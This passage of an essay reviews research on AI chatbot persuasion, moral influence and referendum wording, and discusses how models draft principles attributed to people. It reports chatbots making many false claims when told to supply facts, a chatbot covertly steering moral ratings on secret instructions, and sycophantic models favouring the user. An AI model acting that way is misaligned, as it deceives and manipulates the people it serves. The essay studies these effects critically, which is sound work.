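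Ruth's sister may remember that Ruth has told kind lies to several frightened people, and a model that had seen three hundred of Ruth's judgments might predict her next one better than she could. Ruth could reasonably take either of them seriously as a guide to how she has judged in the past. She could also test a presenter by having them predict her answers to some new cases before she gives them. A presenter who has seen only four of her judgments hasn't earned this trust.

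Ruth's sister may know Ruth's habits better than Ruth does, but Ruth still has to decide whether to keep them. Suppose her sister shows that Ruth always excuses her friends for things she condemns in strangers. Ruth can admit this and still reject the principle that friends deserve more leniency, because she thinks the habit is a fault.

Deference also makes Ruth's answer less useful to the presenter, who is asking her to check the principle. If she says yes because the presenter seems to know best, she would probably have said yes to the rival principle too. When the moral adviser gave reasons on the bridge dilemma, at least 57% of people (75 − 18) would have given whichever answer the adviser recommended, assuming the groups were otherwise alike. A presenter who wants to know what Ruth thinks should therefore not mention what experts or most people think until she has answered. The presenter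 can then tell her what the nurse thinks, and why, and ask whether she wants to change her mind.

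## Persuasion by conversational AI: which features of a message move people

A chatbot can argue for a moral principle and answer each doubt as a person raises it. Researchers have studied this kind of persuasion on a large scale, mostly with political opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues, 707 in all, with chatbots built on 19 language models.

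Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of a set position, and then rated the statement again. Conversations with the most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, left people 11.8 points closer to the chatbot's position than a control group that nobody tried to persuade. In one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

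### What made the chatbots persuasive

| Difference between the chatbots | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of 12 or more draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same, with commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
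| Information about the person | 0.4 |

A model's size mattered less for persuasion than what developers did to it after its initial training. Going by the trend, a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power would gain 3.2 points, slightly less than the gain between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The trend is clear for open models that the researchers fine-tuned in the same way, but not for commercial models considered separately.

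Picking among draft replies worked well on weaker models. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. Using it to select replies increased the opinion shift from the small Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So a presenter doesn't need a leading company's best model to be persuasive.

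Knowing about the participant added only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. Some chatbots had the participant's first rating and reasons for it, and some had also learned from data that included people's age, gender and politics. An extracting model that knows Ruth's judgments could fit its arguments to them, but these results suggest this would give it only a slight advantage. But the chatbots used what they knew to choose arguments, and the experiment didn't test the effect of telling people that they already held the view.

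The researchers also gave the chatbots different instructions on how to persuade. Telling them to supply facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Moral reframing did worse than that general instruction. It has had mixed results when people try it, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it may work better for a human speaker, for example if people think an AI lacks empathy.

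### Many claims, some of them false

The persuasive strategies all led the chatbots to make more factual claims. When told to supply facts, the later GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The correlation was strong, at 0.77, but because there were only eight strategies, its margin of error ran from 0.09 to 0.99.

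The number of claims was not randomly assigned, so the persuasion might have come from something that usually accompanies more claims, such as longer replies. In a later series of experiments, described by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and the AI wrote 294. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words per reply and made it wait about a minute and a half before replying, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. This suggests that quantity matters, but the restriction reduced the length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiments can't separate their effects.

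Chatbots that made more claims also made more false ones. In the 2025 study, 81% of claims overall were rated accurate in fact-checking. For the later GPT-4o, 62% were rated accurate when it was told to supply facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model that tries to produce 25 supporting facts in nine minutes probably runs short of true ones. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. They estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed, while getting 30% of its claims wrong.

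Even a large change of opinion may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared the effects of several strategies on attitudes and on behavior such as signing a petition. A strategy based on facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures. Similarly, the facts that persuade Ruth to accept a principle about honesty might do little to make her more honest. Chatbots can still affect behavior. In the experiments with debaters, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

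### Chatbots with a moral theory

Facts can settle many political disagreements, because people often disagree about what a policy would do. Standard moral dilemmas leave fewer facts to dispute, since they specify what will happen if you act and if you don't. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could still change people's judgments about such dilemmas.

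The researchers built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whatever produces the most well-being overall. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, chosen at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

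In half the dilemmas, harming somebody would do more good than harm, so utilitarianism and deontology disagree. In the other half it would not, so both theories condemn it. Suppose a person rejects a share *C* of the harms that both theories condemn and a share *I* of the harms on which they disagree. The standard method, which Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published in 2013, takes *U* = *C* − *I* as the person's utilitarian inclination, because it measures how much the consequences change their answers. Their deontological inclination is *D* = *I* / (1 − *U*), which is how often they reject harm when the consequences don't determine their answer. Someone who rejects nine of the ten harms that both theories condemn and six of the ten on which the theories disagree has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. A person can score high on both measures.

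The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 is about average and 1 is about one standard deviation.

| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

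Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and had no reliable effect on the other. Just after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. These effects are large. A difference of 0.98 means that a random person from the utilitarian chatbot's group would have about a 76% chance of scoring higher on utilitarian inclination than a random person from the other group. Two weeks later, the differences had fallen to 0.53 and 0.73.

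The first experiment had no group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. This is not a serious problem, because people who became more utilitarian with practice would have done so in both groups. The final session's use of the same 20 dilemmas is a bigger problem. Lyu and colleagues think that two weeks was long enough to limit the role of memory and that people had internalized the arguments, but someone who has discussed smothering a baby or torturing a prisoner with a chatbot could easily remember what they decided. New dilemmas in the last session would have shown whether people had learned a way of judging that they could apply to other cases or were repeating their earlier answers. Also, 34 of the 160 people who began did not finish all three sessions.

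A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group without a chatbot. Compared with that group, the deontological chatbot raised deontological inclination by 0.77 standard deviations and lowered utilitarian inclination by 0.75. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian inclination by 0.67. Participants then rated 11 policies they had not discussed. According to the researchers' statistical model, the deontological chatbot made people more deontological, which lowered their agreement with ten of the policies by 0.22 to 0.52 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect.

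The ten policies included abortion rights, a ban on private guns, compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists. Few people would expect one moral outlook to oppose all of these. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, because deontology makes people wary of doing harm by acting, and adopting any new policy is an act. But people who had just spent a session hearing why one drastic proposal after another was wrong may have become more willing to say no. The researchers could have checked this by wording some proposals so that agreeing meant keeping the law as it was.

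These participants' judgments changed, although none of them had to accept or reject a principle. A model extracting principles from those judgments could therefore have produced different ones depending on which chatbot the participants had talked with, much as it could depending on whether people saw Switch or Push first.

A counterargument can change a moral verdict even without a long discussion of moral theory. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people in Japan about Switch and Push and then showed them ChatGPT's arguments against their answers. About 32% reversed their judgment of Switch and 37% of Push. People who were less confident in their first answer were more likely to change it, but people who trusted AI more were not. Moving from 3 to 4 on the six-point scale counted as a reversal, and no group judged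 the cases twice without an argument in between, so some of the people who reversed their judgments would probably have done so anyway.

### Five minutes with a chatbot in Hong Kong

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a University of Hong Kong study, used everyday misconduct instead of trolley problems. Fifty-three people rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One was a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot, for five minutes each. For the other four, they chatted about something unrelated to morality, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each act again right afterwards, and 47 of them did so again about two weeks later.

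The chatbot used emphasis framing over the course of a conversation, following secret instructions that depended on the first rating. It tried to lower ratings above 5 by drawing attention to things like the pressure the wrongdoer was under, and to raise ratings below 5 by drawing attention to things like irreversible harm. It did this mostly through questions and comparisons, and never said which way it was trying to move the rating.

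Ratings that began above 5 fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation, and to 6.81 two weeks later. Among the 26 people who had also given ratings below 5 and could be followed throughout, the low ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Teng and colleagues conclude that brief conversations can change people's moral values in either direction for at least two weeks.

Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle even without persuasion. Someone who gives the teacher an 8 may usually think the act deserves a 7 but be in a stern mood that day, and will probably give a lower rating next time. This is called *regression to the mean*, and the chatbot always pushed ratings in the same direction as this effect. The fairly stable averages for the control acts (5.58, 5.55 and 5.38 at the three points) don't rule it out, because the average could stay almost the same if high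 ratings fell and low ratings rose.

Teng and colleagues therefore split the control acts into those that people had first rated above 5 and those they had first rated below 5. Over the few minutes of the first session, ratings didn't change reliably in either set, but the ratings that the chatbot tried to change did. The difference was fairly clear for ratings it pushed up (p = 0.008) but only just significant for ratings it pushed down (p = 0.045). So regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the immediate effect.

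The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Over the next two weeks, ratings of the highly rated control acts also fell (p = 0.005), while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered did not fall significantly further. The researchers take this as a sign that persuasion persisted, but it also means that the gap between the two sets narrowed. They needed to compare the change from the first rating to the last in both sets, but they compared only the second rating with the last.

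Using a conversation about cats and dogs as the control is a further weakness. Thinking about an act for five minutes might make people's ratings more moderate, whichever way the chatbot argues. A better control would have been a neutral conversation about the same act, and it would have helped to randomize which way the chatbot argued. The researchers also infer that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants rated both chatbots as about equally likable and convincing. But people can like someone they know is steering them, so it would have been better to ask participants whether they noticed the influence.

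### The same verdict in kinder words

In all of these experiments, both the content and the wording of the chatbots' messages could vary. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to changing only the wording. The study used posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and replies from people and language models telling them that they were. A model then rewrote each reply to be more *receptive*, or willing to engage with the other person's view, while still telling the poster that they were in the wrong. A receptive reply softens its claims, points out areas of agreement, shows an understanding of the other side, and describes what would be better instead of only what was bad.

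Two hundred people compared original replies with rewritten versions of about the same length. They rated the rewritten human replies 1.50 points higher on a seven-point quality scale. They also thought the poster would be more likely to listen to the rewrites, with an average score of 1.00 on a scale from −2 (definitely the original) to 2 (definitely the rewrite). For replies originally written by a model, the differences were only 0.13 and 0.24. Those replies were already fairly receptive, whereas replies from people on Reddit often are not. One in the collection ended, "Grow up and be a damn parent." The large effect for human replies may therefore come more from removing rudeness than from adding anything.

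Raters who agreed that the poster was in the wrong liked the rewritten human replies even more, so they weren't just hoping to see the poster let off. But the rewriting may have softened the verdict somewhat. The automatic check allowed a softer version of the same verdict, and "I think you were probably in the wrong" is a weaker judgment than "You were in the wrong." The researchers also checked the experiment's replies by hand, but only to confirm that the conclusion was the same, not that it was equally firm.

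The main limitation is that the raters were bystanders guessing whether the poster would listen. Nobody asked the posters whether they came to accept the verdict. A poster might listen to a kind reply and still think they had done nothing wrong, or might notice the kindness and miss the criticism.

An experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) gives some reason for caution here. Participants rated how far they were in the right in hypothetical conflicts. A chatbot that took their side raised this rating by 2.08 points, while a more human-like style raised it by only 0.17, which was not statistically significant. The human-like style did increase people's moral trust in the chatbot. A human-like style is not the same as a receptive one, but these results are consistent with style mainly affecting what people thought of the adviser and content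 affecting what they thought of the case.

Isley and colleagues also found that a request for kinder wording can change a model's verdict. They described the same conflict to models in the first and third person, and calculated a score in which 0.5 means the model doesn't favor the person asking. When they instructed two models to be more receptive, the scores rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and from 0.49 to 0.54. When each model first reached its verdict and then rewrote the reply, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50. An extracting model that has to word Ruth's principle tactfully could likewise write a more lenient principle. It would be safer to settle the principle first, then reword it and check that both versions imply the same thing for a range of cases.

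### From a conversation to a sentence

A written message can persuade people without a conversation. In the 2025 study, people who only read a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved 6.9 points, about two thirds as far as people who talked with it. People also follow recommendations about what to do in a dilemma, even when no reasons are given. But a 200-word message can include several arguments, and a recommendation answers a question that the person is already facing. A principle such as "If someone asks about something important in their own life, tell them the truth" gives no arguments and doesn't answer a question the reader is already facing.

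It also contains no factual claims that Ruth could learn from, and an emotive word such as "betray" adds none by itself. Chatbots seem to persuade by supplying information, but if "betray" makes Ruth more likely to agree, it usually does so in some other way. The success of fact-filled conversations is therefore almost no evidence about whether emotive or abstract wording works.

Some recent experiments vary the phrasing of a short statement. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), participants saw a topic worded either for or against a position. The favorable wording increased initial support on two topics, penalty shoot-outs and weight-loss drugs. It did not reliably affect how far people later changed their minds on any topic. So phrasing may affect someone's first answer without changing how open they are to what they hear next.

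*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) reports that among students who had opened at most one card of further information, choices differed by 19 percentage points between gain and loss wording. Among students who had opened more, there was no clear difference. The students decided how many cards to open, so the more curious ones may have been harder to sway anyway. Each topic also appeared with only one wording, so differences between topics may explain the result. If the pattern is real, it fits the experiments on euphemism, where the choice of words mattered less once people had read a detailed description of the act.

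If 70% of people accept one wording of a moral principle and 75% accept another, researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to record people's answers before any chatbot started arguing, since an argument that shifts opinions by 10 points could easily hide the effect of the wording.

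## Who controls the wording: referendum questions, a public constitution and AI-written group statements

Researchers can give different people different wordings of a principle, but everyone in a referendum answers the same question, so somebody has to choose its wording. In the UK, the government usually proposes the question, the independent Electoral Commission tests it on voters, and legislators then settle it. AI developers have asked the public what principles a chatbot should follow, and one team has had a model write statements on behalf of a group. These procedures differ in who writes the text, who can object to it, and whether the people whose views it is meant to express approve it.

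### Testing a referendum question

When a bill in Parliament specifies a referendum question, section 104 of the *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* requires the Electoral Commission to consider the wording and publish any views on its "intelligibility". The Commission interprets this broadly. According to its *Referendum on law-making powers of the National Assembly for Wales* (2010), it may suggest changes to a question's language, structure and framing, but not to its substance. The Commission's guidelines ask for a question that is easy to understand, to the point and unambiguous, and that doesn't mislead voters or encourage them to favor one answer.

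A research agency ran focus groups and interviews for the Welsh referendum. Participants first answered the question as if they were voting and marked any words they found difficult. They then discussed what the question meant, why there was a referendum and what would change, and suggested improvements. The Commission also consulted political parties, likely campaigners, and specialists in plain language, accessibility and Welsh.

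The draft repeatedly mentioned "devolved areas", meaning subjects on which the Welsh Assembly had some power to make laws. Some participants took this to mean "deprived areas" or "developing areas". A few people who had understood the issue beforehand were less sure of it after reading the question. The drafters had not tested the text on voters, and could hardly have predicted either problem.

The draft also asked "Do you agree", which some participants heard as "Do you agree with me?" and felt made it harder to say no. The Commission thought "Should the Assembly..." was the most neutral opening in English, but in Welsh the answers would be "It should" and "It should not", which would make awkward slogans for the Yes and No campaigns. It therefore suggested "Do you want the Assembly...", which it considered equally neutral and which worked in both languages. It did not have time to test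 all of its new wording on voters.

The Commission's officials told MPs that its advice is not binding and that a full assessment takes 10 to 12 weeks (Exiting the European Union Committee, *The progress of the UK's negotiations on EU withdrawal*, 2019).

### "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?"

The Scottish Government, led by the pro-independence Scottish National Party, wanted its 2014 referendum to ask "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence* describes how the company tested this question for the Electoral Commission in late 2012, interviewing 203 people and holding ten focus groups. Participants found the question clear and could answer it as they intended, but both supporters and opponents of independence thought that "Do you agree" was biased towards yes. Ashcroft (2013), in *Electoral Commission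 rejects SNP’s biased referendum question*, quotes a voter who felt free to say no, "but it goes against the grain with that word". The Commission recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?" and the Scottish Government accepted.

Participants didn't expect the original wording to affect the result much, except perhaps among people who were very undecided or "easily led". The Commission had another reason to change the wording. According to the Courier, John McCormick, the electoral commissioner for Scotland, said that a referendum question must "be, and be seen to be, neutral". People who lose a vote are less likely to accept the result if they think the question was rigged, even if the wording changed no votes.

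The Commission's interviews could show what people thought of the wording, but not how many votes it would move. Polls that give different wordings to different people can measure that effect better. Michael Ashcroft, a former deputy chairman of the Conservative Party, commissioned one in 2012, with 3,090 people in three groups (New Statesman, 2012). Support for independence was 41% when the question began "Do you agree", 39% when it began "Do you agree or disagree", and 33% when it asked whether Scotland should become independent or remain part of the United Kingdom. With about a thousand people in each group, the difference between 41% and 39% could easily be due to chance, but the drop to 33% is too large to put down to chance.

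In *Would the Scots vote for independence?* (2021), Ford, Johns and Garry randomly assigned 2,837 Scots to one of three questions. Support for independence was above 50% when the question used the words "Do you agree", and lower with the question on the 2014 ballot. It was lowest when the options were to "remain in" or "leave" the United Kingdom, falling below the 45% who had voted for independence in 2014. The difference between the highest and lowest figures was only just statistically significant.

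There is fair evidence that naming both options lowers support for independence, but little evidence that "Do you agree" matters much by itself. The 2021 result is harder to interpret because most Scots had voted to remain in the European Union, and Ford and colleagues suggest that some supporters of independence might be uncomfortable voting for anything called "leave".

### How "or leave" got onto the ballot

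The question for the 2016 referendum on the European Union had a similar history. In 2013 the Commission found that a few people didn't know whether the UK was a member. LSE's *The Electoral Commission's advice to Parliament about the wording of any referendum* quotes its conclusion that every yes-or-no version that made the UK's membership clear still seemed somewhat biased to voters. The Commission therefore offered Parliament two wordings, and the government later put the first in its bill: "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?"

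After more testing, the Electoral Commission (2015) recommended the second wording, which added "or leave the European Union" and replaced yes and no with the two options. People had objected that the shorter question mentioned only one option and that "yes" meant keeping things as they were. The Commission didn't think the shorter question was significantly leading, but it worried that people campaigning to leave might not regard a vote to remain as legitimate.

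Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum* found two polls from 2015 that had tried both kinds of wording. When the question named both options, the lead for staying in fell from 18 points to 10 in one poll and from 27 to 18 in the other. In Scotland, the same change had reduced support for independence, so it doesn't always help or harm the status quo. In both countries, support fell for whichever side had been "yes".

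Leave won the referendum by 3.8 points. If the new wording had the same effect on the vote as in the polls, Remain would have won by 4 or 5 points under the old wording. This is far from certain, because the polls were small and voters had another year to think about the question. Number Cruncher Politics pointed out that the wording also determined the campaigns' names, which could have had their own effects. A pollster writing in Chatham House's *The EU Referendum vote will go to whoever offers a safer future* (2015) expected the issue itself to matter more than any preference for saying yes.

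Adding "or leave" made the question more balanced but didn't explain what leaving would involve, which Commission officials told MPs in 2019 they had found people did not sufficiently understand. Independence is ambiguous too. These Islands, a pro-Union group, reported that 12% of people who would vote yes believed Scotland could become independent and remain in the United Kingdom. The University of Edinburgh's *A Question of Fairness?* welcomed the Commission's change to the Scottish question but argued that even the Commission could not make it unambiguous. People who chose the same option on the ballot may have meant quite different things by it, as did the voters who told Prothro and Grigg that they supported minority rights.

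### From public statements to a constitution

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans what rules a chatbot should follow (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

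The organizers supplied some initial example statements and removed submissions that were hateful, irrelevant, nonsensical or repetitive. They then chose statements with support across the opinion groups that the software identified from people's votes. According to *C3AI* (2025), people rather than a model then grouped the selected statements and rewrote them as principles. Four of the project's leaders, Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth, Liane Lovitt and Deep Ganguli, did this work.

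Rewriting was necessary because constitutional AI trains a model partly by having it choose between two answers. In an invented example, "The AI should never lie" might become "Choose the response that is least dishonest." If both answers contain a lie, both are unacceptable under the first wording, but the less dishonest one is still preferred under the second. The person who wrote the original might be happy with this, but the rewording has changed the verdict.

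Merging statements can also change how much influence an idea has. Constitutional AI usually picks a principle at random for each comparison, so ten separate principles against bias would come up ten times as often as one that combined them. An editor who merges them may reduce the idea's effect on the model, even if the merged principle expresses everyone's view accurately.

Participants voted on individual statements but not on the finished public constitution. Anthropic trained one model on this constitution and another on one that its own staff had written. The models were about equally capable, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias. This is good evidence that the principles worked for training, but not that participants would have recognized them as their own.

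*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the project as a step towards more democratic AI but warns that it involves "a kind of rule by the majority". Requiring support across opinion groups partly answers this, because a large group couldn't outvote a smaller one that the software had identified. But it gives little protection to people who are too few to form a group, such as users with a rare disability. It also tends to exclude contentious principles. Participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so neither position got into the constitution.

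OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment project asked people to judge answers rather than propose rules. More than a thousand people in various countries compared answers to sensitive requests and explained their preferences. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave, and used the disagreements to identify possible changes. It adopted some changes and published its reasons for rejecting or postponing others. Participants' judgments affected the content of the rules, but OpenAI decided which changes to make and how to word them.

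### A model that writes for a group

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine gives participants more control over the final text. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented it in *Science* in 2024 and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his theory of public deliberation.

Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines these predictions to select the most promising ones. The members rank the selected statements and criticize the winner, and the first model uses their criticisms to write a new set. The members then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

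The research involved 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the model is better than a skilled mediator. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average.

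Participants may have preferred the statements partly for their clear prose, as critics argued about GPT-4's moral explanations. The rise in agreement is also hard to interpret. Participants may have learned from each other's reasons, but seeing a statement that was supposed to represent the group could also have influenced them, just as hearing what most people think could.

Selecting drafts for their predicted popularity could also reward vagueness. Everyone in a group might approve of "Any change to the voting age should be fair to young people" and still disagree about whether sixteen-year-olds should vote. Tessler and colleagues found that the system's successful statements took account of dissenting views as well as the majority's, which partly eases this worry. But they acknowledged that the system couldn't check facts or keep a discussion on topic.

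Melanie Garson, an expert in conflict resolution at University College London, raised two further concerns in the *Guardian*. Some minorities might be too small to influence a group's statement even if the outcome affected them badly. Participants also had no chance to explain their feelings to each other, which can help people empathize with those they disagree with. The second concern matters more if the statement is supposed to result from mutual understanding than if the aim is only to find wording that a group can accept.

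| Procedure | Who writes the text | Who decides on the final version | Do the people concerned approve the wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK referendum | Usually the government | Legislators, advised by the Electoral Commission | No, they only answer the question |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Participants, then the organizers | The organizers | No, they vote on earlier statements |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | OpenAI | OpenAI | No |
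| Habermas Machine | A language model | The group, by ranking drafts | Yes, though a minority may still object |

### Who shapes an induced principle

Before Ruth sees a principle drawn from her judgments, somebody has chosen a model to extract it, instructions for that model, a rule for selecting among its suggestions, and an interface. Each choice can change the wording of the principle or her response to it. For example, DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and GPT-4o-mini derived quite different principles from the same data.

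The instructions are easier to examine because some researchers publish them. Clifford and colleagues told their model to write "DIVERSE and NUANCED principles" explaining why a person had preferred one answer to another. The model had to generalize from the specific differences between the answers, make each principle conceptually distinct, and keep each to 20 words or fewer.

These are reasonable instructions for getting a useful list, but they also affect which reasons the model attributes to the person. Someone may have preferred an answer just because it was shorter. If the model must give several distinct and nuanced reasons for that choice, it will probably have to make some up.

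"If someone asks about something important in their own life, tell them the truth" has 14 words. Adding "unless they will soon forget the answer and be hurt by it again" would bring it to 27. The word limit would also force the model to shorten the sentence drastically or leave out the exception that Ruth is most likely to want.

Bell and colleagues also ask for abstraction in their prompts. In the first prompt, they tell the model not to mention specific things from a person's reasons and to "capture the large ideas expressed". In a later prompt, for summarizing several principles as one, they tell it not to highlight contextual details. Abstraction makes the principles more widely applicable and probably easier to accept.

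Instructions can also add exceptions to a principle. Clifford and colleagues used a second prompt to refine principles that often gave the wrong answer. The prompt included cases where the principle had failed and an instruction to add conditions or exceptions. One of the resulting principles favored concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". When a model applied the principles, it reproduced 65.5% of the choices held back for testing with the refined lists and 64.5% with the ordinary lists, a difference within the margin of error. The instructions, rather than people's choices, therefore largely determined how many exceptions a principle had.

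A model may also change the tone of a text without being asked. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Abeer Alessa and colleagues found that models' summaries changed the sentiment of the original in more than a fifth of cases. The texts included product reviews but not moral judgments, so the figure may not apply to Ruth. But if she said that hiding a diagnosis was "probably wrong, though I can see why people do it", a summary could easily keep the judgment and lose the hesitation.

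Clifford and colleagues compared two rules for choosing which candidate principles to keep. The first, from Inverse Constitutional AI, scores each principle separately. The second adds whichever principle most improves the accuracy of the whole list. With refined principles, the two kinds of list reproduced 66.4% and 66.0% of the held-back choices, but they read very differently. In one example, half of the first ten principles chosen by the first rule were about giving concrete examples or specific details, in slightly different words, while the second rule produced a more varied list. Someone shown the first list as a description of their values might conclude that they cared about little except detail.

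Even a fixed list leaves some decisions to whoever applies it, because it has no rule for resolving conflicts between its principles. Clifford and colleagues had a model read the whole list and choose answers, and compared these with the answers from a simple majority vote among the principles. With the ordinary principles, the two methods agreed only 73.4% of the time. If Ruth accepted a principle about honesty and another about kindness, the carer could not tell from her agreement which should come first.

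Ruth makes the final choice, but the designer of the interface decides which options she has. A screen with the question "Do you agree?" and buttons for yes and no resembles the first draft of the Scottish question. A screen that shows two principles and lets her choose either, both or neither makes it easier for her to object.

### What would give the person more control?

Independent testing is good at finding misunderstandings that the writer would not have suspected, like the confusion over "devolved areas". It makes sense to spend ten weeks testing a question for millions of voters, but nobody will do this for a principle meant only for Ruth. A constitution for a widely used chatbot is more like a referendum question, and its developers could afford to pay an independent group to test the final wording.

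A presenter could have several language models apply an individual principle to a range of cases and look for disagreements. Clifford and colleagues recommend a similar method for finding unstable principles for people to examine. They estimate that the roughly 350,000 model calls behind their results cost $250. At that rate, applying Ruth's principle to 50 cases with six models would cost about 20 cents. This could reveal that "important" is ambiguous, but it wouldn't show how Ruth understands the word, and the models might all use a reading that she rejects.

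Showing rival wordings deals more directly with the problem that several principles fit the same judgments. Ruth could see the principle about important questions beside the one about answers a person can use, with the dementia case to show how they differ. This takes more of her time, and whoever picks the alternatives still has considerable power. A presenter could steer her toward one principle by putting it next to a silly one. It would be better to choose rivals that fit her judgments equally well, put them in random order and let her reject them all.

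Ruth could also rewrite the sentence herself. The Habermas Machine shows that people's criticisms can improve a model's draft. But when the Electoral Commission asked people in Wales to suggest better wording, very few could, partly because they didn't know what terms like "devolved areas" meant. Ruth understands truth and kindness, but she may still find it hard to put a principle into words, and she may keep most of the model's draft because it is already there. Asking her to write a rough version before she sees the model's would reduce the draft's influence, though this would be better suited to people who enjoy writing.

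Publishing the prompts takes almost no effort and lets outsiders see whether a model was told to generalize or omit details, as they can with the prompts of Clifford and Bell and their colleagues. Few people who receive a principle will read the prompts, so publishing them mainly helps researchers and regulators. The disclosure is incomplete unless developers also name the model and the selection rule.

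### If no wording is neutral

One might object that all of this only replaces one influence with another. Plain language, for instance, may favor a yes vote. The Journalist's Resource describes a 2022 study of 240 registered voters in Ohio, which found that people who know little about a proposal are more likely to vote for it when the wording is simple. When the wording is difficult, they tend to vote no or not vote at all.

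The way a proposal refers to the status quo can also affect how people vote. *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording* (2017) reports an experiment with five policies affecting the rights of minority groups, in which this framing changed the share of people voting for a measure by 5 to 8 percentage points. The effect was largest among the least informed people, so giving people more information might do more good than further changes to the wording.

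Ipsos' *How much does the referendum question matter?* points out that if several reasonable wordings give slightly different results, we can't know which comes closest to the "real" level of support. Some voters may not have a settled view for any wording to measure, as Rini suggested of some philosophers.

This is a good objection to calling any wording neutral, but some wordings are still better than others. "Devolved areas" misled people about what they were voting on, and "Do you agree" made people on both sides suspicious. Testing can remove faults like these even if no perfect question exists.

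A presenter can also show Ruth several versions of a principle and let her explain her answers, which a returning officer can't do because a ballot can carry only one question and the count has to produce one result. If she accepts "tell them the truth" but rejects "never keep the truth from them", the presenter doesn't have to decide which answer is the real one. Ruth might say that the second version sounds as if it rules out waiting until the person is calmer, and she could then write that exception into the first.
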